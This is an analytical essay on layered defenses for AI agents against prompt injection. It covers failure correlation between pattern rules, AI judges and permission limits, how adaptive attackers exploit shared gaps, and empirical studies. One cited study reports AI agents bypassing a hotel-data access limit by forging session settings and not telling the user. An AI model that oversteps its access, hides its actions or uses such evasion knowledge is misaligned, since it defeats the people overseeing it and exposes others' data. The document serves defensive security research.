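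Littlewood and colleagues note that most advice on diversity rests on experience with faults, not failures. A precaution might keep two programs from sharing many bugs but have little effect if those bugs rarely cause failures. Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly insist that developers check whether safeguards fail on different inputs, since safeguards that look different may fail on the same ones.

The best argument for using all three conditions is that designers rarely know which shared cause will matter. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty and says engineers use more of it when they are less certain or when failure would be worse. In more recent, more targeted work for the nuclear industry, Oak Ridge National Laboratory considers which kinds of diversity could compensate for particular common causes of failure, once an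 assessment has shown that a safety system needs diversity.

Useful differences between layers can also disappear after an update. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that classified network sessions as clean or as attacks. Its accuracy rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test sessions that it had previously classified correctly. If another layer had also been weak on those sessions, the more accurate network could have let through attacks that the stack used to catch.

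### Why structural and heuristic defenses might fail separately

Supporters of layering often recommend pairing a structural defense with a heuristic one because the two seem to fail for unrelated reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) makes a similar case for combining a model's judgment with deterministic checks. Code and configuration determine what the checks do, so an attacker can't change their results through persuasion. For that reason, the model's approval can't override a rejection by the checks. The model is useful because it can recognize harmful meanings that the checks can't.

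A permission limit fails when an administrator allows too much, which has no obvious connection to an email misleading the model that acts as judge. On this view, knowing that an attack got past the limit should barely help predict whether it will get past the judge, so the covariance of their failures should be close to zero.

This can be stated exactly. For a deterministic limit,

joint miss rate = (share of attacks that the limit permits) × (judge's miss rate on those attacks).

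The covariance is zero only if the judge misses the same share of the attacks the limit permits as of all attacks. In the table above, the judge misses 2% of the permitted attacks and 10% overall, so the covariance is −0.04. If the limit instead permitted the persuasive requests and blocked the crude attempts, the two defenses would work just as differently as before, but 90 attacks would get past both instead of 10, and the covariance would be +0.04.

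The argument must therefore also assume that permitted attacks are no harder to judge than forbidden ones. This is plausible if attackers ignore permissions, but less so for attacks that misuse legitimate authority, because these are permitted and also tend to look like ordinary work.

Patil (2026), in *CivicShield*, offers a more general argument for low correlation. He proposes seven layers for protecting government chatbots and measures how much information two layers' features share, on a scale from 0 to 1. Patil claims that the correlation between the layers' failures can't exceed this "feature overlap" by more than a small allowance for attacks that work whatever features a layer uses. For his layers, he caps the allowance at 15% of the lower of the two layers' miss rates. He accepts that the layers that analyze meaning would tend to fail together.

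Patil's claim is right when the overlap is zero, because verdicts based on independent features are themselves independent. But a small overlap doesn't guarantee a low correlation. Suppose two layers each read 100 independent yes-or-no features, all equally likely to be yes or no, and share only one, so their overlap is 1%. If both layers miss exactly the attacks that have the shared feature, they miss the same half of all attacks and φ is 1, but Patil's bound would be less than 0.09.

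Tests can support adding a deterministic defense without showing that its failures are uncorrelated with a model's. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an output filter prevented every leak in 15,000 attacks. A stack of defenses that relied on the model still leaked, but its worst leak in 5,000 attacks had a severity of 0.10, compared with at least 0.9 for each of those defenses alone. The filter's results are a good reason to use it, but because it missed nothing, they can't show whether its misses would coincide with the model's.

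## The view that a capable attacker cancels the benefit

A joint miss rate is an average over attacks, so it depends on how often each attack occurs. Engineers who study pumps can learn from experience how often each kind of failure occurs, but in security the attacker sets the frequencies and can choose to send only attacks that work.

Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of attack on the email agent. The pattern filter misses 100 of them, the judge misses 100, and 10 kinds get past both. If every kind is equally common, the joint miss rate is 1%, exactly what independent layers would give. But an attacker who finds one of the ten can use it every time and always succeed. Write w(x) for the share of attempts that are of kind x, and let m(x) be 1 if both layers miss that kind and 0 otherwise. Then

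joint miss rate = the sum, over all kinds x, of w(x)·m(x).

A tester who weights every kind of attack equally finds that 1% get past both layers. An attacker who uses only one of the ten kinds that both layers miss succeeds 100% of the time. The worst case is the largest value of m(x), which is 1 whether the layers share one gap or a hundred.

MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the extreme example of a program that accepts one kilobyte of input. About 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs are possible, and 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave. Trying a billion random inputs a second wouldn't hit one of these before the end of the universe, but someone who understands the program might find one. The security expert in the dialogue adds that any process that strongly selects for unusual outcomes creates the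 same danger, even without an enemy.

Attackers who adapt to layered AI filters can defeat them, as McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, report.

### A smaller gap takes longer to find

The attacker still has to find one of the ten kinds of attack that get past both layers. If he tries the kinds in random order without repeating any, he needs (N + 1)/(k + 1) attempts on average, where N is the total number of kinds and k is the number that get past both layers. Suppose the company also notices 5% of failed attempts and shuts the attacker out the first time it notices one.

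| Kinds that pass both layers (of 1,000) | Average joint miss rate | Worst case | Average attempts to find one | Chance of success before being shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 100% | about 10 | 69% |
| 46 | 4.6% | 100% | about 21 | 49% |
| 10 | 1% | 100% | 91 | 17% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 100% | about 500 | 2% |

The first row describes two layers that miss exactly the same attacks, and the second is the earlier case with a failure correlation of 0.4. Reducing that correlation to zero makes the attacker's search more than four times as long and cuts the chance of success from 49% to 17%. Correlation therefore matters even against an attacker who has to search.

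The last column depends on the company seeing the attacker's failed attempts. If it notices none of them and the attacker can keep trying, every figure in that column becomes 100%. The same happens if the attacker can practice somewhere else. Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini (2016), in *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems*, point out that attackers may be able to buy a copy of an industrial control system and study it in their own laboratory. A company whose judge is a model that anyone can download has a similar problem, because the first attempt it receives may be one that already works. And if an attacker shares a gap that took months to find, the next attacker doesn't have to search for it.

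Assuming random search also favors the defender. Experienced attackers start with whatever they expect to work, so the table's attempt counts are better for comparing stacks than for predicting how long one will last.

Gashi and colleagues calculated how much work a second barrier adds for attackers who can search for keys undetected for years. In their example, a motor controller receives sensor readings through three encrypted channels and acts on what at least two of them report. To forge readings, an attacker needs the keys to two channels, or a single key if all the channels share one. Gashi and colleagues assume some weakness has reduced the number of possible keys enough to make a search worthwhile.

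Let τ be the attacker's effort as a fraction of the work needed to try every possible key. With a shared key, the chance of success is τ. With separate random keys, the best strategy is to find one key and then start on the next. Each search takes a fraction of the full work that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the attacker succeeds if the two fractions add up to no more than τ. For τ up to 1, the chance of this is

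chance of success = τ²/2.

An attacker who would settle for a 20% chance of success therefore needs about three times as much effort as with a shared key. An attacker who would settle for a 2% chance needs about ten times as much, but one who wants near certainty needs only about twice as much. Gashi and colleagues conclude that separate keys greatly strengthen encryption that is already fairly strong and do little for weak encryption.

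This case favors layering because random keys are independent, so finding one doesn't help find the next. But if attempts take almost no time or money, requiring ten times as many adds little protection. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder raised a more basic doubt about measuring security by the attacker's work, because attackers at the time often got in through a flaw that let them skip the search.

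### One strong barrier or several weak ones?

If attackers will eventually find any shared gap, it may be better to build one barrier without gaps. The expert in MIRI's dialogue argues for this using a password file as an example. A programmer who fears that someone will read the file might encrypt it and hide the key elsewhere on the computer, so that a thief has to steal both. The expert asks why the programmer doesn't hide seven keys. A thief who has obtained the file and the first key can probably read the whole disk, so the remaining keys would add little.

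Her own solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, which lets the computer check a password but not recover it. The system then no longer depends on the file staying secret. She wants a main defense that "is supposed to just work", with a simple argument for why it does. She compares a series of weaker defenses to twenty amateur codes used one after another, which an intern at the US National Security Agency could break in an afternoon.

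In the Effective Altruism Forum post *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, OscarD (2025) makes a similar argument about the attacker's ability. A hostile state that knows of unpublished software flaws could get through any number of consumer firewalls and virus scanners with little extra effort, so OscarD would prefer one highly secure layer. Chris Leong replied that six children standing in front of a tank aren't defense-in-depth.

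In the simplest version of this argument, an attacker beats every layer below their skill level, so a stack is only as strong as its strongest layer. If ten layers each stopped 90% of attackers, they would all stop the same 90%, and so would the stack as a whole. This resembles the Eckhardt–Lee model, except that the variation is between attackers rather than inputs.

An attacker can be good at one skill and bad at another, though. Someone who writes very persuasive emails may be no good at finding errors in a permission system, so a stack of defenses that requires both skills will stop people who have only one. This helps less against hostile states and superhuman AI, the adversaries that concern OscarD most, because they might have every skill they need.

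Another commenter, zeshen, objected that safety engineers add a second barrier because the first may fail even if it seems excellent, and that they aren't choosing between many weak barriers and one strong one. OscarD answered that resources are limited, so money spent on a new layer can't go toward strengthening an existing one. That matters to a company deciding what to build, but it is a weak reason to reject a cheap second layer once the company has made the first as strong as it can.

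Even MIRI's expert accepts extra defenses as fallbacks, as long as they don't make the system harder to understand or easier to attack. For example, after hashing the passwords, she would still stop people from reading the password file, in case someone has secretly broken the hash.

The case for a fallback is that the main barrier may be flawed. Suppose a company is 99% sure that its barrier is sound, but believes any determined attacker could get through if it isn't. The chance that such an attacker succeeds is then 1%. A second layer with an even chance of stopping that attacker would cut this to 0.5%, provided the two layers don't share the same flaw.

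OscarD acknowledges that even carefully checked code can contain an unknown flaw. He would still prefer one strong, easily checked argument that a superintelligent AI is safe to several vaguer ones, though he admits that strong arguments like this are hard to find. He also worries that researchers might build many minor layers because the main problem seems too hard.

Extra components can also give attackers new opportunities. Gashi and colleagues consider a designer who chooses at random among five encryption suppliers, one of which sells a product with a fatal flaw known to attackers. If the designer uses one supplier for all three channels, there is a 20% chance that attackers can both read and forge messages. With three different suppliers, attackers can't forge readings, because they control at most one channel. But the chance that they can read at least one channel rises to 60%. Similarly,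 each additional vendor whose judge reads the company's email is another place the email could leak from.

In *Network Diversity*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe a network in which an attacker can reach a storage server through either of two web servers. Running different software on the two web servers doesn't increase the least effort an attacker needs, since breaking into one is enough, and it gives him a second product to search for flaws. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure both the least effort and the average effort, because the least effort alone would show no change. By contrast, an attack has to pass all of the email agent's layers, so a new layer does no harm of this kind unless it also opens another way in.

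### Limiting what a successful attack can do

A working structural defense can give a guarantee that holds whichever attack someone chooses. If the permission limit works, m(x) is 0 for every attempt to mail the spreadsheet outside the company, so an attacker gains nothing by choosing among them. MIRI's expert favors allowing only approved actions over forbidding known bad ones for much the same reason, since the designers then don't have to think of every attack in advance.

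Limits can also cap the damage from successful attacks. If the agent can send only 20 messages a day and an employee checks the log every three days, an attacker who gets past the filter and the judge can send at most 60 messages before the next check. Without the daily limit, the number of messages would depend on how fast the agent can write.

Payment cards show that a leaky system can be tolerable. In a reply to the follow-up dialogue, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a commenter who had worked in fraud prevention wrote that identity thieves already have most people's card details. Few people panic, because they rarely hear of anyone losing much money and banks can refund what thieves take. Banks and other companies also pay for help detecting fraud. The average loss is a sensible measure here because there are many losses, mostly small and reversible.

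However, a refund can't undo the leak of a trade secret, and a daily cap doesn't help if the first message contains the salary spreadsheet. The permission limit also doesn't stop attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, like the earlier one that used a colleague's compromised account.

### Do lessons from nuclear safety carry over?

Dung and Mai borrow from nuclear safety. A common objection to doing so is that no one is trying to make a reactor's pumps and sensors fail together. An intelligent adversary can cause two failures at once even if they would almost never coincide by chance, so a low correlation in ordinary operation offers little reassurance. Garcia and colleagues (2013) make a milder version of this point about computer systems, arguing that the assumption of separate failures is easier to justify for power cuts and disk crashes than for security flaws, which several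 components may share.

The objection is much weaker when the analysis finds that layers fail together. If two layers miss the same inputs by accident, an attacker can use those inputs, so an adversary only worsens the overlap that Dung and Mai found. Two of their seven conditions, models that pretend to be aligned and AI systems that collude, already involve deliberate behavior. Some harms also involve no adversary, such as when an agent deletes the wrong folder by mistake, and for these an average over ordinary use is the right measure.

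Risk analysts have had a similar dispute about terrorism. Rios and Rios Insua report that Ezell and colleagues defended the use of standard engineering methods, while Cox and others objected to treating terrorists' actions like random events. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) argue that a defender's forecast can become wrong when an attacker learns it. Suppose experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker knows the ranking. If he avoids the top two because the defender is ready for them, and the bottom two because they probably won't work, he will choose the third, and the two attacks ranked most likely will never happen. In a companion piece, Brown and Cox (2011) add that such a forecast can be less accurate than a random guess.

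Keeping the estimates secret doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may learn things the defender doesn't know. In the paper's main example, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can cut the deaths from B to 100,000 and leave A undefended, or cut the deaths from either attack to 200,000. The attacker may be able to find out in advance whether an attack would work. These figures imply the following expected deaths.

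| What the attacker can find out in advance | Defend heavily against B | Defend lightly against both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Concentrating on B is best only if the attacker can't learn anything useful. Since the defender may not know what the attacker can learn, Brown and Cox recommend choosing the option whose worst expected loss is smallest, which here means defending against both. Their example concerns targets rather than layers, but a company that tunes every layer to last year's most common attacks takes the same risk as a defender who protects only against B.

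An adversary who can learn can also decide that an attack isn't worth attempting. Brown and Cox suggest that credible information about countermeasures could therefore reduce the threat, whereas the random faults a reactor must be protected from can't be deterred. For the email agent, deterrence would mean convincing attackers that the search is long and that someone is watching. That is unlikely to deter an attacker who can practice on a private copy.

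## Do structural and heuristic defenses fail on different attacks?

Supporters of pairing structural and heuristic defenses expect the covariance of their failures to be close to zero, since a badly set permission seems unrelated to a misleading email. To test this, researchers must run both kinds of defense on the same attacks. Yang's October 2026 preprint, which compares pattern rules with AI judges, comes closest to such a test. The only earlier measurement Yang found for a stack of AI defenses covered jailbreak safeguards that all depended on the same model.

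Yang used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, such as shell commands. According to their labels, a gate should block 560 of them, allow 379 and warn about 180. One layer has 174 rules, each of which searches the action for a text pattern. The other four are judges, chat models that read the action and give a verdict. They are Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every layer can allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a human.

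Each action came with a human-written description, which Yang hid from the judges because it often revealed the answer. On one set of 87 harmful actions, a fifth judge missed five without the descriptions and none with them.

### How much the misses overlap

A layer misses a harmful action if it allows the action or only warns about it. If a referral to a human counts as a catch, Opus and Haiku each miss 59 of the 560 harmful actions, and the rules miss 75.

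| Pair | Missed alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | about 8 | 7 |
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | about 6 | 29 |

Both judges miss the same 5.2% of the harmful actions, almost five times the share expected if they failed independently. Yang finds a failure correlation (φ) between −0.04 and 0.04 when the rules are paired with any of the four judges, and between 0.15 and 0.60 for the six pairs of judges. The overlap is statistically significant for every pair of judges but for no pair that includes the rules.

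To make stacks easier to compare, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of equally accurate, independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate. Let g be the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. If n independent layers each missed a share g of attacks, all of them would miss a share gⁿ. Setting gⁿ equal to the measured joint miss rate and solving for n gives

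n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g).

For the rules and Opus, g is √(0.134 × 0.105), or about 0.119, and the joint miss rate is 0.0125. So

n = ln(0.0125) / ln(0.119) = −4.38 / −2.13 ≈ 2.1.

For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and the joint miss rate is 0.052, so

n = ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) = −2.96 / −2.25 ≈ 1.3.

On this scale, the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer. All four judges together equal about 1.8 layers, fewer than the rules and Opus combined.

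If the miss rates differ, n stays above 1 even when the weaker layer adds nothing, so Yang reports the lowest possible value, or floor, next to each result. For the rules and Opus, the floor is 1.06, low enough for the result of 2.1 to be informative.

### Actions referred to a human

GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human, while the other judges each referred between 2 and 17. Yang had no data on human reviewers, and therefore scored every result twice, first counting referrals as catches and then as misses.

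How much GPT-5.5 appears to add depends heavily on the method. The table shows how many of the 560 harmful actions get past each stack.

| Stack | Referrals count as catches | Referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|
| Three Anthropic judges | 26 | 32 |
| Three Anthropic judges and GPT-5.5 | 5 | 19 |
| Three Anthropic judges and the rules | 4 | 4 |
| All four judges and the rules | 2 | 2 |

GPT-5.5 looks almost as good an addition as the rules if referrals count as catches, but the rules are a much better addition if referrals count as misses. Of the 21 extra actions GPT-5.5 seems to catch, it blocked only 13 and referred the other 8.

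Yang found five conclusions that depended on the scoring method, and in all five, counting referrals as catches favored GPT-5.5. For example, GPT-5.5's failures seem only weakly correlated with those of the other judges when referrals count as catches, with φ between 0.15 and 0.25. Under the other scoring method, φ is at least 0.33, similar to the values for other pairs of judges.

The contrast between rules and judges holds whether or not referrals count as misses. When they do, any two judges together are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, while the rules plus any one judge are worth 1.9 to 2.1.

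### How firm is the result?

Failing to detect a correlation does not show that there is none. Yang tried to show independence using the odds ratio, which is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules also miss, divided by the odds that it misses an action the rules catch. A ratio of 1 means the judge's misses are unrelated to the rules' misses. Yang decided in advance to treat a pair as practically independent if the data confined its ratio to between 0.5 and 2.

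None of the four pairs passed. For the rules and GPT-5.5, the 90% confidence interval ran from 0.31 to 10.02, so the data are compatible with anything from a tendency to miss different actions to a strong tendency to miss the same ones. All four pairs met a looser standard, a φ below 0.30, but so did a pair of judges whose failures clearly overlapped. Yang concluded that this standard couldn't establish independence.

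Pooling the 1,119 actions, which come from three collections, also hides differences between kinds of work. In one collection, no harmful action got past both the rules and a judge, so φ is slightly negative. In the other two, φ is typically about 0.1, compared with about zero in the pooled data. One of these two covers cloud services and infrastructure. The rules made 46 of their 75 misses on its 87 harmful actions, while the judges caught nearly all 87, and this difference lowers the pooled correlation.

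Yang also estimated odds ratios that adjust for differences between collections. They range from 1.7 to 4.0 for the four pairs, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 in the pooled data. None is statistically distinguishable from 1, but all are above 1, the direction of shared misses. A company could therefore see more shared misses than the pooled figures suggest, depending on the kind of work its agent does.

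The three collections also come from the same project as the rules. Its developers tuned the rules on the first collection and patched them after seeing failures on the second, so the rules' miss rate of about 6% on those two is probably too optimistic. On the unfamiliar cloud collection, the rules missed 52.9%. A layer that misses more than half of all attacks can't reduce another layer's misses by much, even if the two layers' failures are unrelated.

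Every layer missed more than half of 558 risky shell commands written by another team. The rules missed 431, and the three judges Yang tested missed between 336 and 407. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, pairs of the rules and a judge scored between 0.43 and 0.49, while pairs of judges scored between 0.11 and 0.19. The rules still complemented a judge better than another judge did, but they were only about halfway to independence. Much of the overlap disappeared once Yang compared commands of similar difficulty, as the Eckhardt–Lee model would lead one to expect.

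The contrast held when the judges changed. When Yang repeated the main test with fixed model versions, an older version of Sonnet missed 21 harmful actions, whereas the newer version had missed 95 in the original test. Yet when referrals counted as misses, pairs of judges were again worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers, and the rules with a judge were worth 1.9 to 2.2. This suggests that the difference between the two kinds of pair is more stable than any one judge's accuracy.

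Nobody adapted the harmful actions to the defenses, so the results apply to a fixed set of actions. An attacker who worded an action to avoid all the patterns would only have to get past the judge.

### Do judges from different vendors overlap less?

Using judges from several vendors doesn't seem to help much. Pairs that included GPT-5.5 did slightly better than pairs of Anthropic judges, but this is hard to interpret because GPT-5.5 often referred actions and the records of how it was run have gaps. Yang therefore added a judge from a third vendor, DeepSeek, with complete records. Its pairs with the other four judges were each worth between 1.3 and 1.4 layers, about the same as two Anthropic judges. The pair of DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 was worth about 1.3 layers when referrals counted as misses, even though the two companies developed their models separately.

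Yang could not determine why judges miss the same actions. To check whether certain tricks fool all of them, Yang looked at commands that attackers had encoded or otherwise disguised. Two judges jointly missed these less often than undisguised commands, whereas tricks that fool every judge would make joint misses more common.

Another possibility is that some actions are harder for any judge. To estimate an action's difficulty for a pair of judges, Yang counted how many other layers missed it. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess overlap, depending on which layers Yang used and how referrals were counted. The rest could come from shared training data, or from difficulty the estimate missed.

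### Better rules that don't improve the stack

The extra cloud rules improved the rule layer but not the stack. Nearly all the additional actions they caught were in the cloud collection, and all four judges had already stopped every one of those.

Yang tested a much cruder layer, a list of 50 patterns that missed 85.7% of harmful actions on its own. Across the four possible groups of three judges, the list stopped a total of nine actions that the judges let through, or two if referrals count as catches. That gain is small, but it is larger than the cloud rules achieved. The full set of 174 rules stopped 86 such actions, or 31 if referrals count as catches.

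The number of multiplication-equivalent layers can fall even when a stack hasn't become any less safe. On the cloud collection, adding the cloud rules lowered the number for the rules and Opus from 2.05 to 1.88, even though exactly one action got past both before and after the change. The rules now caught more actions, but Opus already caught those, so a larger share of the rules' remaining misses were actions that Opus also missed. For this reason, Yang recommends using such measures to choose which layers to combine and then testing the whole stack.

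### Pattern rules are not access limits

These results support combining pattern matching with a model's judgment, but they address only part of the claim about structural defenses. Pattern rules are deterministic but not structural, since an attacker can evade them by rewording an action. Yang lists permission-based gates among the mechanisms that remain untested.

*The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) tested a limit of this kind in hotel management software. Several hotels share one database, and the company has to keep each hotel's records separate. The test user was entitled to see three hotels' records but was working on only one hotel. The researchers gave AI agents ordinary-sounding requests for another hotel's figures, supposedly to compare properties.

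The tool that retrieves bookings had two versions. In the first, the agent names a hotel and the server checks that the user has access to it. Agents requested the other hotel's data in 26 of 41 trials, and the server supplied it every time. The check worked as designed, because the user had access to that hotel too. The email agent's permission limit similarly allows a request to send salaries to a colleague's compromised account.

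In the second version, the tool has no field for naming a hotel, and the user's session settings determine which records it returns. No agent in 56 trials got another hotel's data by asking the tool for it. But in 12 trials the agent got around the limit by using its command line to change the session settings, which the test system kept in a file it could write to. Seven agents edited the file they had been given, and five created a new one. None of the 12 told the user what it had done.

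The company's actual product uses a digitally signed credential, which an agent can't forge without the signing key. Baig and colleagues tried seven kinds of missing, altered or invalid credentials on it, and the server refused them all. But they didn't run the agents against the product.

This limit could fail in ways that have little to do with how persuasive a message is. An administrator might grant access to the wrong hotel, or a programmer might restrict the table of bookings but forget the linked table of guests. In the worst case the researchers found, 15.7% of the links between two tables led to another customer's records. Failures like these suggest that structural and heuristic defenses fail for different reasons.

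The 12 forged settings suggest the opposite. They came from Gemini and an older GPT model, which also obeyed blatant malicious instructions more often than the other models with command-line access. When the tool let agents name a hotel, Gemini obeyed such instructions in 27 of 36 trials and the older GPT model in 18 of 36. Claude and three newer GPT models obeyed them in none of 56 trials and never forged the settings.

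A model that is easy to mislead might therefore also be more likely to attack the limit, in which case the model's own caution and the limit would fail together. The evidence is only suggestive because it comes from two models. The link also looks weak, since Claude handed over the other hotel's data in all 18 trials where the tool allowed it but never tried to forge the settings.

Simply telling agents never to retrieve another hotel's data also worked well. None did so in 33 trials, even though the tool still allowed it. Baig and colleagues tested this only on Claude and the newer GPT models, and with so few trials, the true failure rate could be as high as 10%. They didn't run a separate judge or filter alongside the access limit, so they can't say how often an access limit and a heuristic defense miss the same attack.

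### Intrusion detectors and antivirus programs

Researchers at City, University of London have long measured overlap between more conventional security tools. In *Assessing the Security Benefits of Defence in Depth*, Algaith (2019) analyzed SQL injection attacks on three web applications that ran behind four intrusion detectors in nine configurations. In a SQL injection, someone enters database commands where the application expects ordinary text. All the detectors are heuristic, so the results show what happens when heuristic defenses differ from each other.

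Algaith calls two detectors functionally diverse if they monitor different levels of the system, such as the web server's log and the network. The table shows two such pairs on an application that received 136 successful attacks.

| Pair | Missed alone | Missed by both, if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log monitor for unusual characters, and network detector | 53 and 56 | about 22 | 10 |
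| Log scanner for known attack patterns, and network detector | 102 and 56 | 42 | 56 |

The first pair stopped more attacks than it would have if its two layers failed independently. In the second pair, the log scanner caught none of the attacks that the network detector missed.

Both pairs combine a log with network traffic, so monitoring different levels can't explain the contrast. The detection method might explain it, because the network detector and the log scanner both look for known attack patterns, while the character monitor looks for requests that differ from normal ones. As in Yang's contrast between rules and judges, tools that detect attacks in the same way overlap more.

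The first pair's advantage did not carry over to another application. The character monitor missed 58 of 76 attacks there, and the network detector missed 38. Both missed the same 31, slightly more than the 29 expected if their misses were independent. On the third application, the network detector caught all 245 attacks, so a second detector could not have caught any more. Two tools that complement each other in one system therefore may not do so in another.

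The successful pair also raised false alarms. The character monitor flagged 7 of 45 harmless requests on the first application and 20 of 80 on the second, while the network detector flagged none.

Layers of the same kind can still be worth combining. *Diversity for Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) found this for antivirus programs. The researchers sent 1,599 malware samples to the signature engines of 32 products, each of which compares files with a database of known threats. They repeated this daily for up to 30 days per sample, as vendors updated their databases. No single engine caught every sample every day. After the researchers dropped the six worst engines, 80 of the 325 possible pairs did, as did about half of all groups of three.

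Two engines that together miss nothing aren't necessarily independent, as in Butler and Finelli's example. If two independent engines each fail on 0.1% of the roughly 48,000 tests, the expected number of joint failures is about 0.05, so the most likely result is none.

Bishop and colleagues report that 16 of the remaining 26 engines failed in less than 1% of tests and the other 10 failed in 1% to 10%. If failures were independent, a pair could reach a joint failure rate of 0.1% only if both engines came from the group of 10, which allows 45 pairs. But 131 pairs had joint failure rates between 0.1% and 1%, so at least 86 pairs must have failed together more often than independent engines would, even though separate companies sell the products. Bishop and colleagues didn't measure false alarms, so their data can't show how many more a second engine would add.

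### Why near-zero covariance can mislead

Even if structural and heuristic defenses do have almost zero covariance, that doesn't establish that they work well together. Suppose the email agent's permission limit misses 0.1% of attacks and the judge misses 10%. In the worst case, the judge misses every attack that gets past the limit. Both layers then miss 0.1% of attacks, and

covariance = 0.001 − (0.001 × 0.1) = 0.0009.

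Out of 100,000 attacks, 100 get past both layers. That is a small share, but it is ten times the number expected if the layers failed independently. The judge adds no protection beyond the limit. The failure correlation is low, at about 0.09, because the two miss rates are so different.

The covariance between two layers' failures can never be larger than the lower of their miss rates. If a permission limit rarely fails, its failures will therefore have near-zero covariance with those of any other layer, however much the failures overlap. In that case, near-zero covariance gives no reason to expect the second layer to help.

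If a layer stops nothing, its failures have exactly zero covariance with those of any other layer, because it misses every attack and its misses never vary. Algaith reports that the network detector, with its standard rules, caught none of the 457 attacks on the three applications. Multiplying its 100% miss rate by another tool's miss rate therefore gives exactly the right combined rate, which is the other tool's miss rate.

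The count of multiplication-equivalent layers has the same problem when read without its floor. If one layer misses 10% of attacks and the other misses all of them, the formula gives 2, the same as for two independent layers. The floor is also 2, which shows that the second layer might be useless. The value and the floor are both 1.5 for the permission limit and the judge that adds nothing to it.

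The judge's miss rate on attacks that the permission limit allows is a more useful number. If it is close to the judge's usual 10%, the judge stops about 90% of those attacks. If it is close to 100%, the judge stops almost none of them, yet the covariance is tiny in both cases.

Testers can write attacks that stay within the agent's permissions, such as the one that uses a colleague's compromised account, and send them straight to the judge. This avoids running 100,000 random attacks to find 100 that get past the limit. With 50 such attacks, a judge whose failures were unrelated to the limit's would miss about 5, and a judge that added nothing would miss all 50. Testers could therefore distinguish the two with even a small test, provided the attacks resemble those a real attacker would send.

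## Does reading the input in different forms help?

The company can check for an attack on its email agent at several points. When a message arrives, a filter can read its raw text or altered copies of it. While the model processes the message, a probe can read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network that represent the text at each stage. A probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. Later defenses can read what the model writes or the action it proposes.

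An attack that looks harmless in one form might be obvious in another, because each form leaves something out. The raw message contains the hidden instruction but not what the agent will do in response. The proposed action includes the recipient and the attachment, but not who requested the action.

Layers can also miss different attacks when they read the same form of the input. Yang's rules and judges all read the text of the proposed action, yet they shared few misses. The oldest evidence on whether reading a different form helps further comes from software faults that no attacker had exploited.

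### Running one program on altered inputs

Ammann and Knight, in *Data Diversity*, proposed a cheaper alternative to writing several versions of a program. They ran one program on several inputs that mean the same thing. Programs often fail only in special cases, so a slightly different input might avoid the failure. They call changing the input in this way re-expression. For example, a radar reading is only approximate, so moving it by less than its margin of error gives an equally valid input.

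One way to use it is to run several copies of the program on different re-expressed inputs and take a majority vote. Another is to check the program's output and, if the output fails the check, re-express the input and run the program again. Write p for the chance that the program fails on the original input, and Q for the chance that a re-expressed version of a failing input fails too. If the check is perfect, then with n retries

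chance that every run fails = p·E[Qⁿ].

Q varies because some failing inputs are surrounded by many other failing inputs and some are not. The rate at which two retries both fail is E[Q²] = E[Q]² + Var(Q), so variance in Q raises it, as in the Eckhardt–Lee model. Retries therefore help less than they would if every failing input were equally easy to escape.

*Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) reports how well re-expressing the input prevented failures from seven known faults in programs from the Knight–Leveson experiment. The programs processed radar points with coordinates between −40 and 40, and re-expression moved each point a fixed distance in a random direction. For four of the faults, a single retry with the moved points removed essentially all failures, even when the distance was only 0.001. The table shows the share of failures that remained for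 the other three.

| Fault | One retry, points moved 0.001 | One retry, points moved 0.1 | Three retries, points moved 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.2 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 7.1 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 9.1 | 0.99 | 0.39 | 0.07 |

The differences depend on the size of the region of failing inputs. When the researchers mapped these regions for two faults, they used steps of 0.2 for one and a millionth for the other. A small change to an input easily moves it out of a tiny region but usually leaves it inside a large one. The figures are also based on a perfect check of the output, which few real programs have.

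Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, expect only limited benefit from feeding different inputs to identical software. Two working sensors on an aircraft measure much the same situation, so their readings are unlikely to differ much. Engineers can add artificial noise, but it is hard to change an input enough to avoid a fault while preserving its meaning.

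This is even harder when someone attacks the email agent. Changing a few characters might disrupt an attack that depends on an exact string, but a persuasive request usually remains persuasive after small changes. In Ammann and Knight's terms, such a request lies in a large failure region, and attackers have a strong incentive to look for one.

### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards with 100 harmful requests on two older open-weight models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2 7B. The safeguards use different signals, including altered copies of the prompt. Vicuna was the main target because it is relatively easy to attack, and researchers can't measure how often safeguards fail together if they rarely fail.

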